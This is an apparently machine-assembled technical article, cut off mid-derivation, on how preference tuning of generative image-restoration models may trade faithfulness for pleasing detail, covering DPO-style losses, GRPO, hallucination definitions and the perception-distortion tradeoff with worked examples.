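# Pleasing versus Faithful Outputs in Preference-Tuned Image Restoration

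## How restoration models work and how they are tuned on preferences

Image restoration estimates a clean image from a degraded input, which may be blurred, noisy, low-resolution or incomplete. It includes super-resolution, denoising, deblurring and the reconstruction of medical scans from partial data. Neural networks trained only to minimize average error produce soft-looking results, so much of the field has moved to generative models, which learn what real images look like and add similar detail. Since 2025, researchers have also trained these models on human preferences, or on quality scores that imitate them, a method already common for language models and text-to-image generators. Cai, Li and colleagues (2025) describe *DSPO* as the first work to bring human preferences into the super-resolution of real-world photographs. Such training aims to produce images that viewers like, but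 the added detail may still be false, and the degraded input alone is often not enough to tell.

### One input, many possible originals

When a model enlarges a tiny face in a photograph 32 times in each direction, each input pixel becomes 1,024 output pixels, and the input holds almost no information about how those 1,024 should differ from one another. *Text-guided Explorable Image Super-resolution* (2024) shows restorations at this scale, steered with text prompts such as "boy" and "elderly smiling man", that vary in perceived age, gender, race and accessories. If a boy's face and an old man's face both shrink to the same few pixels, a restoration model given those pixels must still return one face.

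In *Explorable Super Resolution*, Bahat and Michaeli (2019) use a car's licence plate whose middle digit was known to be 1. From a low-resolution image of the plate, the generative model ESRGAN produced a digit that a reader would probably take for a 0. Bahat and Michaeli then tried to fit each digit from 0 to 9 into the restored plate, while requiring that the result match the input exactly when shrunk again. The digits 0, 1 and 8 all fit with only minor flaws, so the low-resolution pixels provided little basis for choosing among them.

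They ran a similar test on a shoulder X-ray. A tear of the supraspinatus tendon typically leaves less than 7 mm between two of the bones. When they shifted the upper bone down to imitate a tear, visible artefacts appeared, which they took as a sign that a tear was unlikely. A poor input can therefore still provide evidence against some possible originals, although the conclusion here also depends on what the network had learned from its training images.

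Behind both cases lies a shortage of equations. The usual model of degradation is

$$y = Hx + n,$$

where $x$ is the original as a list of pixel values, $y$ is the degraded input, $n$ is noise, and $H$ is the operation that loses information, such as blurring and discarding pixels. There are fewer measurements in $y$ than unknowns in $x$. If $H$ averages blocks of four pixels and one block has an average of 100, then four pixels of 100 fit, and so do two black pixels of 0 beside two bright ones of 200. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2021), in *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction*, divide every image accordingly into a measurement component, which the data can fix stably, and a null component, which they cannot. Whatever a model puts into the null component has to come from its prior, that is, from its assumptions about what images of this kind look like.

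Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, work with the feasible set, which contains all the originals that could have produced a given input. The width of this set determines a minimum error for every method. If two originals a distance $d$ apart produce the same input, any single output is at least $d/2$ away from one of them. Iagaru and colleagues conclude that hallucinations can arise from the restoration problem itself, not only from defects in particular models.

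### The average, the most probable, or a plausible original

Originals that fit the input need not be equally likely. The posterior is the probability distribution over originals given the degraded input, and Bayes' theorem gives it as

$$p(x \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,p(x)}{p(y)}.$$

Here $p(x)$ is the prior, $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the original $x$ would produce the input $y$, and $p(y)$ scales the result so that the probabilities add to 1. A model has to reduce this distribution to one image.

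A model can output the average of all the possible originals, weighted by their probability. This average has the smallest mean squared error, and networks trained to match the original pixel by pixel tend towards it. But it is blurred. For example, the average of a crisp 0, 1 and 8 is a grey smear. A model can instead output the single most probable original, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. It can also draw an original at random from the posterior, so that more probable originals come up more often.

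Suppose the posterior for a single pixel gives black (0) a probability of 0.6 and white (1) a probability of 0.4. The average, 0.4, has the lowest expected squared error, 0.24, but it is a grey that neither possible original contains, so it is certain to be wrong. The most probable value, black, has an expected squared error of 0.4. A random draw from the posterior is always black or white, and its expected squared error is 0.48.

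For whole images, *Posterior Sampling for Image Restoration using Explicit Patch Priors* (2021) repeats an older warning by Fieguth that neither the average nor the MAP estimate is a typical sample from the posterior. The paper's random samples look sharper than either estimate but are further from the original on average. A theorem formalizes this tradeoff between realism and distortion (the average difference from the original).

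Most of the restoration models discussed below are diffusion models or close relatives of them. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, and different starting noise leads to a different picture. Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*, study a common family of these methods in which each step follows the sum of two directions:

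$$\nabla \log p(x_t \mid y) = \nabla \log p(x_t) + \nabla \log p(y \mid x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the partly denoised image and $\nabla$ stands for the direction of steepest increase. The first term on the right moves the picture towards images that look real. The second pulls it back towards agreement with the input. False detail can enter through the first term, and the second has little hold on content that the input barely constrains. All this happens in models that nobody has tuned on preferences.

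### Scores with and without the original

Developers grade restorations with two families of metrics. A full-reference metric compares the output with the true original, so it works only when the original is available, often because researchers degraded a clean image themselves. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) is the mean squared error on a logarithmic scale, inverted so that higher is better. SSIM (structural similarity index) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows of the two images. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) measures how much the two images differ in a neural network's internal features, and lower is better.

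A no-reference metric scores the output using only the output itself. MUSIQ, for example, is a neural network trained on human quality ratings to predict how good an image looks. Because the metric doesn't use the true original, a well-drawn 0 and a well-drawn 1 can get the same score, whichever digit was on the plate.

### Sampling, ranking and training

Preference tuning is further training that makes a model more likely to produce outputs that people prefer, or that a model of their judgments rates higher. In a typical procedure, *DP²O-SR* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) takes a trained super-resolution model and generates $M$ candidates for one input by changing the random noise. It scores every candidate with three full-reference metrics, including LPIPS, and six no-reference metrics, including MUSIQ. It rescales the scores for each metric so that the worst candidate gets 0 and the best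 gets 1. The reward is the average of these rescaled scores, with half the weight on the full-reference metrics and half on the no-reference metrics. It excludes PSNR and SSIM because Wu and colleagues consider them poor measures of perceptual quality.

They next pair each of the $N$ highest-scoring candidates, the winners, with each of the $N$ lowest, the losers. With 16 candidates and $N = 4$, that makes 16 pairs. Because the ranking is purely relative, four candidates become winners even if all 16 show a wrong digit.

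Cai and colleagues also used human judges. They made four restorations of each input with different model settings, divided them into regions with an automatic segmentation tool, and had ten image-processing professionals rank the versions of the five largest regions in each of 500 images. They compared regions because a restoration that is preferred as a whole can still be worse in places. In their opening example, the preferred restoration looks sharper overall but contains hallucinated detail in one area where the rejected restoration is better.

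To learn from such pairs, researchers need an assumption about how preferences come about. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization for Image Restoration*, state in a form that fits restoration:

$$P(x_w \succ x_l \mid y) = \sigma\big(r(x_w, y) - r(x_l, y)\big).$$

The left side is the probability that a judge prefers output $x_w$ (the winner) to output $x_l$ (the loser) for input $y$. The reward $r$ is a score for how much judges like an output. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and a reward that is 2 higher for $x_w$ gives about 88%.

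An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate network to estimate $r$ and then trains the generative model to raise it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round the separate network. They express the reward through the model that would be optimal for it:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x \mid y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid y)} + \beta \log Z(y),$$

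where $p^*$ is the optimal tuned model and $Z(y)$ is a scaling factor that depends only on the input. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same input, so $Z(y)$ cancels. Putting the model under training in place of $p^*$ gives the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(y,\,x_w,\,x_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x_w \mid y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_w \mid y)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x_l \mid y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_l \mid y)}\right)\right].$$

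The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, where each entry holds an input, a winner and a loser. $p_\theta(x \mid y)$ is the probability of output $x$ for input $y$ under the model in training, which has weights $\theta$. $p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid y)$ is the corresponding probability under a copy of the model frozen before tuning. The positive number $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss ties the tuned model to the frozen copy. At the start the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by raising the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's above its value under the frozen copy.

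This formula does not include the true original, which can influence training only if the judges or metrics used to choose the winner took it into account.

Diffusion models need one more change, since they do not give $p_\theta(x \mid y)$ directly. The variant called Diffusion-DPO, which Wu and colleagues build on, adds noise $\epsilon$ to an image $x$ to get $x_t$, where $t$ marks the noise level, and has the tuned and frozen models each predict that noise. Leaving the input $y$ out of the notation, the difference between their errors is

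$$\Delta(x) = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t, t)\|^2,$$

with $\epsilon_\theta$ and $\epsilon_{\text{ref}}$ the two predictions. The loss for one pair becomes $-\log \sigma(-\beta[\Delta(x_w) - \Delta(x_l)])$. It falls when the tuned model gets better at denoising the winner than the frozen one, and worse at denoising the loser.

Li and colleagues also show that preferences can steer a model without retraining. They add moderate noise to a finished restoration, denoise it with several diffusion models to get variants, and guide a new denoising run towards the best variant and away from the worst. The undamaged original is normally missing when someone uses a restoration model, so they rank the variants with three no-reference metrics or let a person choose. They keep the noise level between 0.1 and 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to protect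 the structure of the image; at 0.4 they saw significant structural changes.

### Reward backpropagation and GRPO

Reward backpropagation does not use pairs, but it requires a differentiable reward, meaning that one can calculate how a small change in each pixel would change the score. The training program passes this information back through the denoising steps and adjusts the model's weights to raise the reward. *Hallucination Score* (2025) applies one such method, AlignProp, to two super-resolution models. The reward compares features of the output with features of the true original and adds a smaller term based on MUSIQ.

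Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) needs only the score itself. As Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, explain, the method samples a group of $G$ outputs for one input and gives each an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$ and std is the standard deviation. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so, and a clipping rule limits how far one update can go. The same picture can have a positive advantage in a weak group and a negative one in a strong group.

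GRPO works only if the model gives varied outputs for the same input, but many fast restoration models always give the same one. *GDPO-SR* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore injects random noise into a one-step model, then combines GRPO's group advantages with the DPO loss. Its reward weighs PSNR against two no-reference metrics according to how much of the picture is smooth and how much is detailed. If a picture is full of fine texture, its reward comes mostly from the no-reference metrics, although fine texture is what a low-resolution input determines least.

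In all these methods, the reward is a proxy. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that training can exploit flaws in a reward model, and Liu and colleagues consider image reward models especially prone to this. The problem is usually called reward hacking, where the reward rises without an improvement in what it was meant to measure. DPO removes the reward model from the loss but may not remove the problem, because when metrics choose the preferred outputs, their errors carry over into the preference pairs.

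### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers use the word "hallucination" for at least three different things, and the effect of preference tuning can look different under each.

The narrowest use of the term covers content that contradicts the degraded input. Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) call this an intrinsic hallucination in *HalluGen*. Such errors can be found without the original image. Bhadra and colleagues map them by comparing the measurement component of a restoration with a stable estimate computed from the data alone. But this requires knowing how the image was degraded, which is often unknown for ordinary photographs. The test also passes every restoration that fits the input, including the one with the 0 on the licence plate.

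In a wider sense, hallucination also includes content that fits the input but differs from the original image, which Kim and colleagues call extrinsic. Bhadra and colleagues' map for the null component shows errors of this type, but computing it requires full knowledge of the true null component. *CHEM* (2025) reports that Cohen and colleagues similarly define hallucinations as realistic-looking details that do not exist in the true image. It also cites a strict working rule from astronomy that counts an object detected in a restored galaxy image as hallucinated if its centre is more than five pixels from the centre of every object in the true image.

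*Hallucination Score* defines hallucination partly by what a viewer would notice. Content that could not plausibly be present in the low-resolution input always counts as hallucination, but content that merely differs from the original counts only to the extent that it is "perceptually recognizable as anomalous". Garbled text, a malformed face or a changed object scores badly, while new texture is acceptable if an observer would not notice it as out of place.

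Jin and colleagues distinguish Type I hallucinations, which are visible artefacts that one can often identify from the output alone, from Type II hallucinations, which are details that look reasonable until one compares them with the original. Judges who see only the output will vote against Type I but cannot vote against Type II. Tuning on their votes could therefore reduce the hallucinations viewers can see while increasing disagreement with the original, and a reported drop in hallucinations may reflect only the visible ones.

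Even experts can disagree about what counts as a hallucination. When Kim and colleagues had two domain experts mark hallucinated patches in 50 images, their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kim and colleagues cite 0.60 as the accepted minimum. Iagaru and colleagues argue that whether a reconstruction is valid or a hallucination depends on what the application can accept.

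From here on, hallucination means realistic-looking content in an output that the true scene does not contain, or the realistic removal of content that it does contain. This definition is close to that of Cohen and colleagues but adds removal, because a removed lesion can mislead as badly as an invented one. Blur does not count, and neither do small pixel errors, which Jin and colleagues also exclude. Invented leaves on a tree do count, even though they are harmless in a holiday photograph. How much a hallucination matters depends on how the image is used. Checking for one requires the original or another trustworthy record of the scene.

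### Before and after tuning

Generative restoration models invented detail before anyone tuned them on preferences. A comparison between a tuned model and an old, blurry, error-minimising network would therefore mix two effects: the move from averages to plausible samples, and the tuning itself. The effect of tuning alone is

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}\big[h(\hat{x}_{\text{tuned}}, x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[h(\hat{x}_{\text{ref}}, x)\big],$$

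where $x$ is the true original, $\hat{x}_{\text{ref}}$ and $\hat{x}_{\text{tuned}}$ are the outputs of the same model before and after tuning for the same degraded input, and $h$ is the amount of hallucinated content. The question is whether $\delta$ is greater than zero, and for which rewards. The cleanest evidence comes from experiments that hold the starting model, the training images and the amount of training fixed and change only the reward. Studies of medical or forensic systems that nobody tuned on preferences bear on the second term, the false detail that was there already, and leave $\delta$ itself open.

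## What the perception-distortion tradeoff proves

A theorem about realism gives one reason to expect $\delta$ to be positive. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) proved that restoration methods face a limit, at which a method can lower its distortion only if its outputs, taken together, look less like real images. Later papers often connect this result with false detail. Kim and colleagues, for example, cite it when they warn that an emphasis on realism can induce plausible but incorrect structures. The proof does not involve hallucinations or preferences, so the connection needs its own argument.

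### Realism as a distance between distributions

Imagine a judge who sees images one at a time. Half are real photographs, half are outputs of a restoration model, and the judge must tell them apart. Blau and Michaeli tie realism to the success rate of the best possible judge:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\text{TV}}(p_X, p_{\hat{X}}).$$

Here $p_X$ is the distribution of real images and $p_{\hat{X}}$ is the distribution of the model's outputs. The total variation distance $d_{\text{TV}}$, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of images. At a distance of 0.2, the best judge can correctly tell whether an image is real or an output 60% of the time, and at 0 this falls to 50%. Other measures of the difference between distributions, called divergences, can replace $d_{\text{TV}}$, and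 lower values of any of them mean more realistic outputs.

This definition applies to the outputs as a whole and does not compare each one with its original. Blau and Michaeli point out that a model could therefore reach perfect realism by returning random real photographs regardless of its input. No judge could tell its outputs from real photographs, but they would have nothing to do with the scenes they were meant to restore.

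### Why averaging and picking the most probable value both fail

A one-pixel example from Blau and Michaeli shows how a restoration can have low distortion without being realistic. The original pixel $X$ is −1, 0 or 1, with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The input is $Y = X + N$, where $N$ is standard normal noise.

For an input of 0.5, Bayes' theorem gives probabilities of 0.197, 0.268 and 0.535 that the original is −1, 0 and 1, respectively. The weighted average of these values, 0.34, has the lowest expected squared error, but no original has that value. Over all inputs the average varies continuously between −1 and 1, so a judge who knows that originals take only three values can always tell restored values from originals.

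Picking the most probable value avoids these in-between results. It also minimizes the 0-1 distortion, which is 0 when the output is exactly right and 1 otherwise. But with these probabilities, the most probable value is 1 for every positive input and −1 for every negative one, so the output is never 0, even though a fifth of the originals are. The total variation distance is 0.2, so the best judge succeeds 60% of the time.

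Blau and Michaeli found the same two failures in images made of 100 tiles, where each tile was a handwritten digit or, about one time in eleven, a blank. When they added noise and then removed it by averaging, the digits came out blurred. Picking the most probable tile replaced more digits with clean, believable blanks as the noise rose, because the blank is far more common than any particular drawing of a digit. These removals are hallucinations, and they came from a method that minimizes distortion.

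### The perception-distortion function

To describe the limit for every possible method at once, Blau and Michaeli define

$$P(D) = \min_{p_{\hat{X}|Y}} d(p_X, p_{\hat{X}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X, \hat{X})] \le D.$$

The minimum is over all methods of turning an input into an output, including randomized ones. $\Delta$ is any full-reference measure of distortion, and $d$ is a divergence. $P(D)$ is therefore the best realism a method can achieve with an average distortion of at most $D$.

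For any divergence, this function never rises as $D$ grows. Every method that meets a strict limit on distortion also meets a looser one, so loosening the limit cannot make the best available realism worse.

If $d$ is convex in its second argument, as total variation and most common divergences are, then $P(D)$ is convex too. This is because choosing at random between two methods for each image gives a mixture whose average distortion is the weighted average of theirs, while its distance from real images is at most the same weighted average of their distances. Convexity means that when distortion is already near its minimum, reducing it slightly further requires a large loss of realism, and when realism is already high, improving it slightly requires a large increase in distortion.

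None of these steps uses any property of $\Delta$, so the result still holds if squared error is replaced with SSIM or a neural network's features. But a function that never rises can also be flat, in which case more realism would not add distortion. For instance, without the value 0 in the one-pixel example, picking the most probable value gives −1 and 1 half the time each, exactly as in the originals.

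Blau and Michaeli show that such cases are fragile. The output with the lowest expected distortion for a given input depends only on the posterior for that input. Changing how often each input occurs, while keeping every posterior fixed, therefore changes the distribution of originals but not the best outputs. Only random sampling from the posterior produces outputs that match the distribution of originals after every such change. But if random samples all achieve the lowest distortion, no single output is best. So whenever the degradation loses information and the best method is unique, an arbitrarily small change in the data can make that method unrealistic. If several methods tie for the lowest distortion, at least one of them is unrealistic, though another may be perfectly realistic.

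### What perfect realism costs in squared error

Blau and Michaeli also prove an upper limit on the squared error needed for perfect realism. Sampling from the posterior is perfectly realistic and has exactly twice the minimum error. Given the input, the original and the sample are independent draws from the same distribution, so their expected squared deviations from the mean are equal and add up. Doubling the squared error lowers PSNR by 3 dB, so perfect realism never requires a larger drop than that.

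Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, found the exact curve for one measure of realism, the Wasserstein-2 distance. To compute it, one pairs outputs with real images so that the average squared difference within pairs is as small as possible, and then takes the square root. The lowest error possible at a distance $P$ is

$$D(P) = D^* + \big(\max(P^* - P,\, 0)\big)^2,$$

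where $D^*$ is the error of the posterior mean and $P^*$ is the distance between its outputs and real images. The formula holds for every distribution of images. It implies that the first gains in realism are cheap, since a method that goes halfway from $P^*$ to 0 pays only a quarter of the full price.

Matching the distribution of the originals can raise the mean squared error by well under 3 dB. For example, let $X$ be a single pixel drawn from a standard normal distribution, and let $Y = X + N$, where $N$ is independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. The posterior mean is $Y/2$. Any estimate $aY$ has a mean squared error of $1 + 2a^2 - 2a$ and a variance of $2a^2$. The originals have a variance of 1, so the estimate matches their distribution when $a = 1/\sqrt{2}$. Its error is then $2 - \sqrt{2} \approx 0.59$, compared with 0.5 for the posterior mean, an increase of about 0.7 dB.

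| Estimate | Variance of outputs | Mean squared error | Loss in PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean, $Y/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| Rescaled input, $Y/\sqrt{2}$ | 1 | 0.586 | 0.7 dB |
| Random draw from the posterior | 1 | 1.0 | 3 dB |
| Random draw that ignores the input | 1 | 2.0 | 6 dB |

The last three estimates are all perfectly realistic in Blau and Michaeli's sense. The rescaled input is one of them, and it contains no invented content. It differs from the posterior mean only in having more contrast, because the posterior mean is too close to zero on average.

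When data are missing, however, realism can require random noise. Suppose an image has two independent standard normal pixels, and the input reveals the first exactly but gives no information about the second. The posterior mean sets the second pixel to 0 and has an error of 1. A realistic output must give the second pixel a variance of 1, and because the input gives no information about that pixel, its value must be random. This raises the error to 2, an increase of the full 3 dB. Freirich and colleagues prove more generally that, for Gaussian data, perfect realism requires a component of random noise independent of the input when the input has fewer dimensions than the original, as in super-resolution.

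Most photographs probably fall between these two examples. Freirich and colleagues show, under a simplifying assumption about image statistics, that posterior sampling achieves perfect realism with the least distortion only when the input determines part of the image completely and the rest not at all. They consider that unlikely in most practical cases. Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2024) therefore avoid posterior sampling in *Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow*. Their method first predicts the average, then uses a generative model to make it realistic while changing it as little as possible. It consistently outperformed earlier methods on various restoration tasks.

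### When the judge also sees the input

Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, connect realism with hallucination more directly, by way of uncertainty. They measure uncertainty by entropy power,

$$N(X) = \frac{1}{2\pi e}\, e^{2h(X)/d},$$

where $h$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, and $d$ here is the number of pixel values. For a single normally distributed number, entropy power equals the variance. The inherent uncertainty of a restoration problem is $N(X \mid Y)$, the spread of possible originals that remains once the input is known. The uncertainty of a particular method is $N(\hat{X} - X \mid Y)$, the spread of its error.

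Given the input, output and original are independent, and an inequality from information theory then yields

$$N(\hat{X} - X \mid Y) \;\ge\; N(\hat{X} \mid Y) + N(X \mid Y).$$

If a model always returns the same output for an input, the first term on the right is 0 and the bound equals the inherent uncertainty. If the outputs for each input follow the posterior exactly, the two terms are equal and the bound is twice the inherent uncertainty. Between these ends, Cohen and colleagues multiply the inherent uncertainty by a factor

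$$\eta(P) = 2e^{2P/d} - \sqrt{\big(2e^{2P/d} - 1\big)^2 - 1},$$

which falls from 2 at perfect realism ($P = 0$) towards 1 as $P$, a Rényi divergence, grows. At $P = 1$ the factor is 1.04 for one pixel and 1.75 for 100. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff is more severe for large images. Part of that difference comes from the scale, however, because the divergence adds up over independent pixels and $P = 1$ is a much stricter demand on 100 of them than on one.

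The doubling depends on a stricter notion of realism than Blau and Michaeli's. Cohen and colleagues compare the outputs for each input with the posterior for that input, then average over inputs. This corresponds to a judge who sees the degraded input next to each image. The judge would catch the rescaled estimate $Y/\sqrt{2}$ every time, because real originals vary for a given input, while this output is always the input divided by 1.41. Only posterior sampling passes the stricter test perfectly, so perfect realism always raises the squared error by the full 3 dB. *Traversing Distortion-Perception Tradeoff using a Single Score-Based Generative Model* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) derives the whole curve for a Gaussian posterior with total variance $V$. For $P$ up to $\sqrt{V}$, the curve is $D(P) = V + (\sqrt{V} - P)^2$, which gives $2V$ at perfect realism.

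Uncertainty in this sense measures how much the error varies, so a model can have low uncertainty and still return a false picture. Because entropy does not change when a distribution shifts, a model that always returns the same wrong digit for a blurred licence plate has the lowest possible uncertainty, as does the posterior mean.

Cohen and colleagues tested their theory on fourfold super-resolution of the BSD100 photographs, with models ranging from the error-minimizing EDSR to ESRGAN and latent diffusion models. No model combined low uncertainty with high perceptual quality. Near this empty region of the tradeoff, modest gains in quality came with large increases in uncertainty. Diffusion models that filled in missing parts of images showed the same pattern, and example outputs looked more hallucinated as quality rose.

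These experiments are weaker evidence about hallucination than the paper's wording suggests. Instead of counting false details, Cohen and colleagues used an upper bound on uncertainty, computed from how the errors vary and correlate. That bound is closely related to mean squared error, so its strong correlation with distortion is unsurprising. In the main experiments, they measured perceptual quality with no-reference metrics, which do not use the input and so do not capture the stricter realism of the theorem. They also compared different models, so the trend does not show the effect of a change in training alone.

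### Moving along the curve after training

A model's position on the curve need not be fixed during training. Freirich and colleagues proved that any point on the curve can be reached by taking a weighted average, pixel by pixel, of two restorations, one with the least possible error and one with the least error that perfect realism allows. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 do something similar with a single generative model, letting users choose the balance between accuracy and realism for each image.

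Wang and colleagues scale the variance of the noise that a diffusion model adds during denoising by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At 0 the model returns the posterior mean, and at 1 it returns a posterior sample. In between, the outputs keep the same average but have $\lambda$ times the posterior variance. In the one-pixel Gaussian example, the error would be $0.5 + 0.5\lambda$. Wang and colleagues prove that this is the best possible tradeoff under the stricter notion of realism when the posterior is Gaussian.

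Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-wise Distortion-Perception Traversal in Zero-shot Inverse Problems with Diffusion Models*, start from the most probable original, which takes less computation than the average, then add noise to it and run posterior sampling from there. More noise gives more realism, and the maximum amount is equivalent to ordinary posterior sampling. Their proof that the most probable original is close to the average requires a posterior with a single peak. They argue that one original usually dominates and report that the approximation still works in more general settings. But if a plate could show a 0, a 1 or an 8, the posterior has several peaks, and even the "low-distortion" starting point may show a clear but false digit.

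In *Flow Map Denoisers*, Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra (2026) train one network with an adjustable setting called the lookahead. At its lowest value the network returns the average image, and at its highest it turns the noisy input into a realistic image without adding randomness. They prove that the settings trace the optimal curve when the images follow a Gaussian distribution with independent pixels of equal variance. The curve here is for Blau and Michaeli's weaker notion of realism, which FID, a common score for collections of images, is also meant to capture.

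Moving from the lowest to the highest setting on motion-blurred pictures of animal faces lowered PSNR from 25.40 to 23.31 dB and improved FID from 20.37 to 14.04 (lower is better). LPIPS, a full-reference metric like PSNR, improved from 0.347 to 0.207. The sharper images were thus closer to the originals by LPIPS but further from them by PSNR, so a reward that includes LPIPS may not prevent a drop in PSNR. In some tasks, such as filling in a large missing box, the results did not move steadily in one direction.

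None of these controls needs human ratings or changes the model's weights. If a preference-tuned model's outputs look sharper but have higher error than the untuned model's, tuning may only have moved the model to a different point on the same curve, which these controls could also have reached without tuning.

### Does realism require hallucination?

The theorems force a tradeoff only on methods that have reached the limit. Blau and Michaeli plotted 16 super-resolution methods by realism and by each of six full-reference metrics. In every plot, the corner for high realism and low distortion was empty, and near it, more realistic methods had higher distortion. Methods further away could improve on both. Freirich and colleagues simply blended the outputs of EDSR and ESRGAN, and the results were more realistic than SRGAN's, with about the same root mean squared error (18.15 against 18.09).

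Zilberstein and colleagues' comparison contains a much larger gap. Using the same trained network on the motion-blurred animal faces, OT-ODE reached a PSNR of 16.73 dB and an FID of 77.53, while their own method at its most realistic setting reached 23.31 dB and 14.04. Further training could in principle produce such gains. Nobody knows exactly where the limit lies for real photographs, so the tradeoff alone does not determine the sign of $\delta$. A preference reward can also favour images that are not typical of real photographs, in which case the theorems about realism are of little use for working out what the model gained.

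Distortion is also a poor measure of the false details that matter most. In an image of a million pixels with values from 0 to 1, invented texture that is off by 0.02 everywhere gives a mean squared error of 0.0004. A false lesion of 10 by 10 pixels that is off by 0.5 gives 0.000025, a sixteenth as much, and a PSNR of 46 dB. Iagaru and colleagues note that root mean squared error and SSIM often miss hallucinations of this size. Learned metrics may not solve this, because they add up errors over the whole image and, according to Kim and colleagues, remain insensitive to sparse hallucinations. Realism scores have a similar weakness. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) warns that metrics based on distributions or on full images may miss hallucinations confined to a small area. A model could therefore move along the perception-distortion curve without changing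 how many false lesions it produces, or produce more of them with no visible change in its position.

Both axes are also averages, whereas a radiologist reads one scan at a time. Iagaru and colleagues study what can go wrong on a single image. Suppose two originals differ only by a small detail and produce almost the same input. A model that restores the detail accurately when it is present will tend to insert it when it is absent. They call this detail transfer and give exact conditions for when it occurs in models whose every output is realistic and consistent with the input. Such a model cannot transfer a detail larger than the greatest difference between originals that share an input. But some transfer of small details is unavoidable if noise barely changes the model's output, or if its outputs for one input are all very similar. In this analysis, the model adds a false detail to one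 image because it restores the real detail accurately in another, and average distortion can remain low.

The general theorem allows any distortion measure, so $\Delta$ can be chosen to count false objects and ignore texture. If the input determines which objects are present and leaves only texture uncertain, every sample from the posterior shows the right objects. The model can then be perfectly realistic without showing false objects, and the curve is flat. This is the case in which several methods tie for the lowest distortion and one of them is realistic. If the input doesn't determine which objects are present, realism can increase distortion. For example, when a digit on a plate is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 8, any output with a crisp digit is wrong at least two times in three, while a grey smear shows no false digit. Realism therefore requires false content only where the input does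 not determine content that a realistic image must show. Blau and Michaeli found the tradeoff less severe in experiments with measures that capture semantic similarity, which is consistent with a milder tradeoff for meaning than for pixels.

A restored image cannot answer such open questions. In *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019) add a third quantity to the tradeoff, the error rate of a classifier that sorts the restored images into two classes. They prove that the lowest achievable error rate never rises as the limits on distortion and realism loosen. They also prove that the best possible classifier does no better on restored images than on the degraded inputs. A posterior sample can do worse than the best guess from the degraded input. For the earlier pixel, which is black with probability 0.6 and otherwise white, a sample is right 52% of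 the time, while always guessing black is right 60% of the time.

However, a person or an existing classifier is not the best possible classifier, and may classify a restored image more accurately than a blurred one. When the degradation is unknown, Liu and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed classifier and choosing the restoration method based on that classifier's errors. When the degradation is known, they recommend classifying the degraded input without restoring it first.

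## How a preference reward changes what a model shows

A perfectly realistic model shows details as often as they occur in real photographs. If three in ten patches of skin have a scar, it shows a scar in three of every ten patches it restores. But a preference reward scores images one at a time, so if plain skin scores higher than scarred skin, a model earns the most reward by showing plain skin every time. Some researchers want super-resolution to make this kind of choice. In *Augmenting Perceptual Super-Resolution via Image Quality Predictors*, Zhang, Rangrej and colleagues describe the desired result as the plausible solution with the highest image quality. How far tuning moves a model in that direction depends on the reward and on how strongly the training limits changes to the model.

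### The optimum of a penalized reward

The standard objective is the average reward minus a penalty for departing from the untuned model. For a degraded input $y$, training looks for the distribution of outputs $p$ that achieves

$$\max_{p}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(x \mid y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid y)}\right].$$

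The first term is the average reward $r$ of the outputs $x$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence in the second term is 0 when the tuned model behaves exactly like the untuned model $p_{\text{ref}}$, and it grows as the tuned model often produces outputs that were rare from the untuned model. The coefficient $\beta$, the same number as in the DPO loss, is the penalty for each unit of divergence.

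*Direct Preference Optimization* derives the solution in a few lines. Define a new distribution

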